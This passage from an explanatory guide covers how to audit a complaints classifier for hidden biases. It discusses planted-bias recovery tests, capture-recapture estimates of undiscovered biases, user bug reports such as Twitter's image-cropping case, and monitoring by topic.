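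This was an easy test. The instructions required the model to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, while the natural effects were at most 6 percentage points. More importantly, Arcuschin and colleagues chose the 20 factors from those their search had already proposed. The experiment shows that the search can confirm a strong bias once it has proposed the factor, but not how often it proposes the right one.

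At the complaints desk, a colleague could choose 20 biases without consulting the tester. One might subtract 0.1 from the score of any message that mentions a steel bracelet. The tester then runs the complete search and records where it loses each bias:

| Stage | Hidden biases remaining |
|---|---|
| Colleague hides them | 20 |
| Language model proposes the factor | 11 |
| Test pairs pass the quality check | 10 |
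| Statistical test confirms the effect | 9 |

The search finds 45% of the hidden biases and misses most of the others at the first stage. Adding messages to the statistical test would find at most one more bias, so the tester should collect more ideas instead, for example by showing the model more messages or asking people who work at the desk.

The tester and the colleague also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a recovery. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) tries to identify the hidden bias of a dataset by finding the words whose embeddings are closest to it. For a dataset biased towards Catholicism, the closest words included "spirituality" and "god", which reveal the theme but not the denomination. Similarly, a search that proposes "jewellery" has partly recovered the bias against steel bracelets. The tester could reasonably count this separately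 from an exact match.

### Estimating the total from two lists

A colleague can plant biases in a classifier to test how well a search finds them, but this doesn't measure how many real biases remain. Two teams can roughly estimate that number by searching the same classifier separately and comparing the biases they confirm. Ecologists do something similar when they catch, mark and release animals, then count how many marked ones are in a second catch.

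Suppose the first team finds 20 biases and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's biases. If it also found half of all biases, and its own total is 15, there must be about 30:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the teams found 25 different biases, so about five are missing. If the teams had eight biases in common instead of ten, the estimated total would rise from about 30 to 37.5. They therefore need a rule for deciding when two descriptions, such as "turbans" and "head coverings", count as the same bias.

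The calculation assumes that a bias found by one team is no easier for the other team to find than any other bias. But both teams will find the famous stereotypes, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the classifier has 75 biases, of which nine are so well known that both teams are sure to find them. The first team also finds 11 of the 66 obscure biases, and the second finds 6. They would share about 11 × 6/66 = 1 of these by chance. The teams have again found 20 and 15 biases, with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30, although both teams have missed 50 biases.

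Some biases may be ones that neither team can find. If nobody on either team reads Punjabi, both will miss prejudices about Punjabi words, and the overlap between their findings won't show the gap. Two language models are likely to miss many of the same biases because they learn from much of the same text. Two runs of the same search are even worse, since their overlap mostly measures how repeatable the search is. A better pair would be a language model and a group of Sikh, Muslim and Jewish shop assistants. But if the teams divide the topics between them, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

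### Reports from people and monitoring in use

People who use a system can find biases that its developers' tests missed. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping program often kept white faces and cut out Black ones. The company said it had tested the program for racial and gender bias before release and found none, but its later analysis found a small preference for white faces. In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for finding further problems, and entrants reported that the program also favoured young, slim faces, and Latin script over Arabic.

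Users could upload two faces and see which one the program kept, but few of the retailer's customers can make a similar comparison. A Sikh assistant can't see what score a complaint about her would have received if she were Christian. She might notice only that her manager speaks to her about complaints more often than to her colleagues. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The retailer can get more reports by letting staff and customers enter two versions of a message and compare the scores.

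Interviews can suggest biases to test for even if nobody has noticed a problem with the classifier. The Dutch survey and the telephone interviews in Africa, for example, produced stereotypes that American testers might not have thought of. A classifier may have learned only some of the prejudices that people hold or have encountered, so the tester can check each one with the same paired test used for a language model's suggestions. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues also accepts factors from people, and they used this option when they compared Spanish with other languages.

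Monitoring works best for features that occur often. Suppose staff rate 2,000 random messages without seeing the classifier's labels. Among the messages they rated positive, the classifier labels 12% of those with spelling mistakes as negative, but only 4% of the others. This suggests a bias that needs testing, because messages with spelling mistakes may also differ in other ways, such as length. Monitoring can't reliably detect bias involving a group that customers mention twice a year, so rare groups need interviews and purpose-written test cases.

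An average over all messages can also hide bias. Staab and colleagues cite earlier research that found little bias in the average chatbot conversation but larger biases in particular domains. The retailer should therefore compare error rates by topic and read the messages behind any large difference. If the tester comes to suspect accents and the paired test confirms the effect, the tester adds accents to the list as a new factor with two values, mentioned and not mentioned. The plain test set's coverage then falls to 50% until someone writes the missing test cases.
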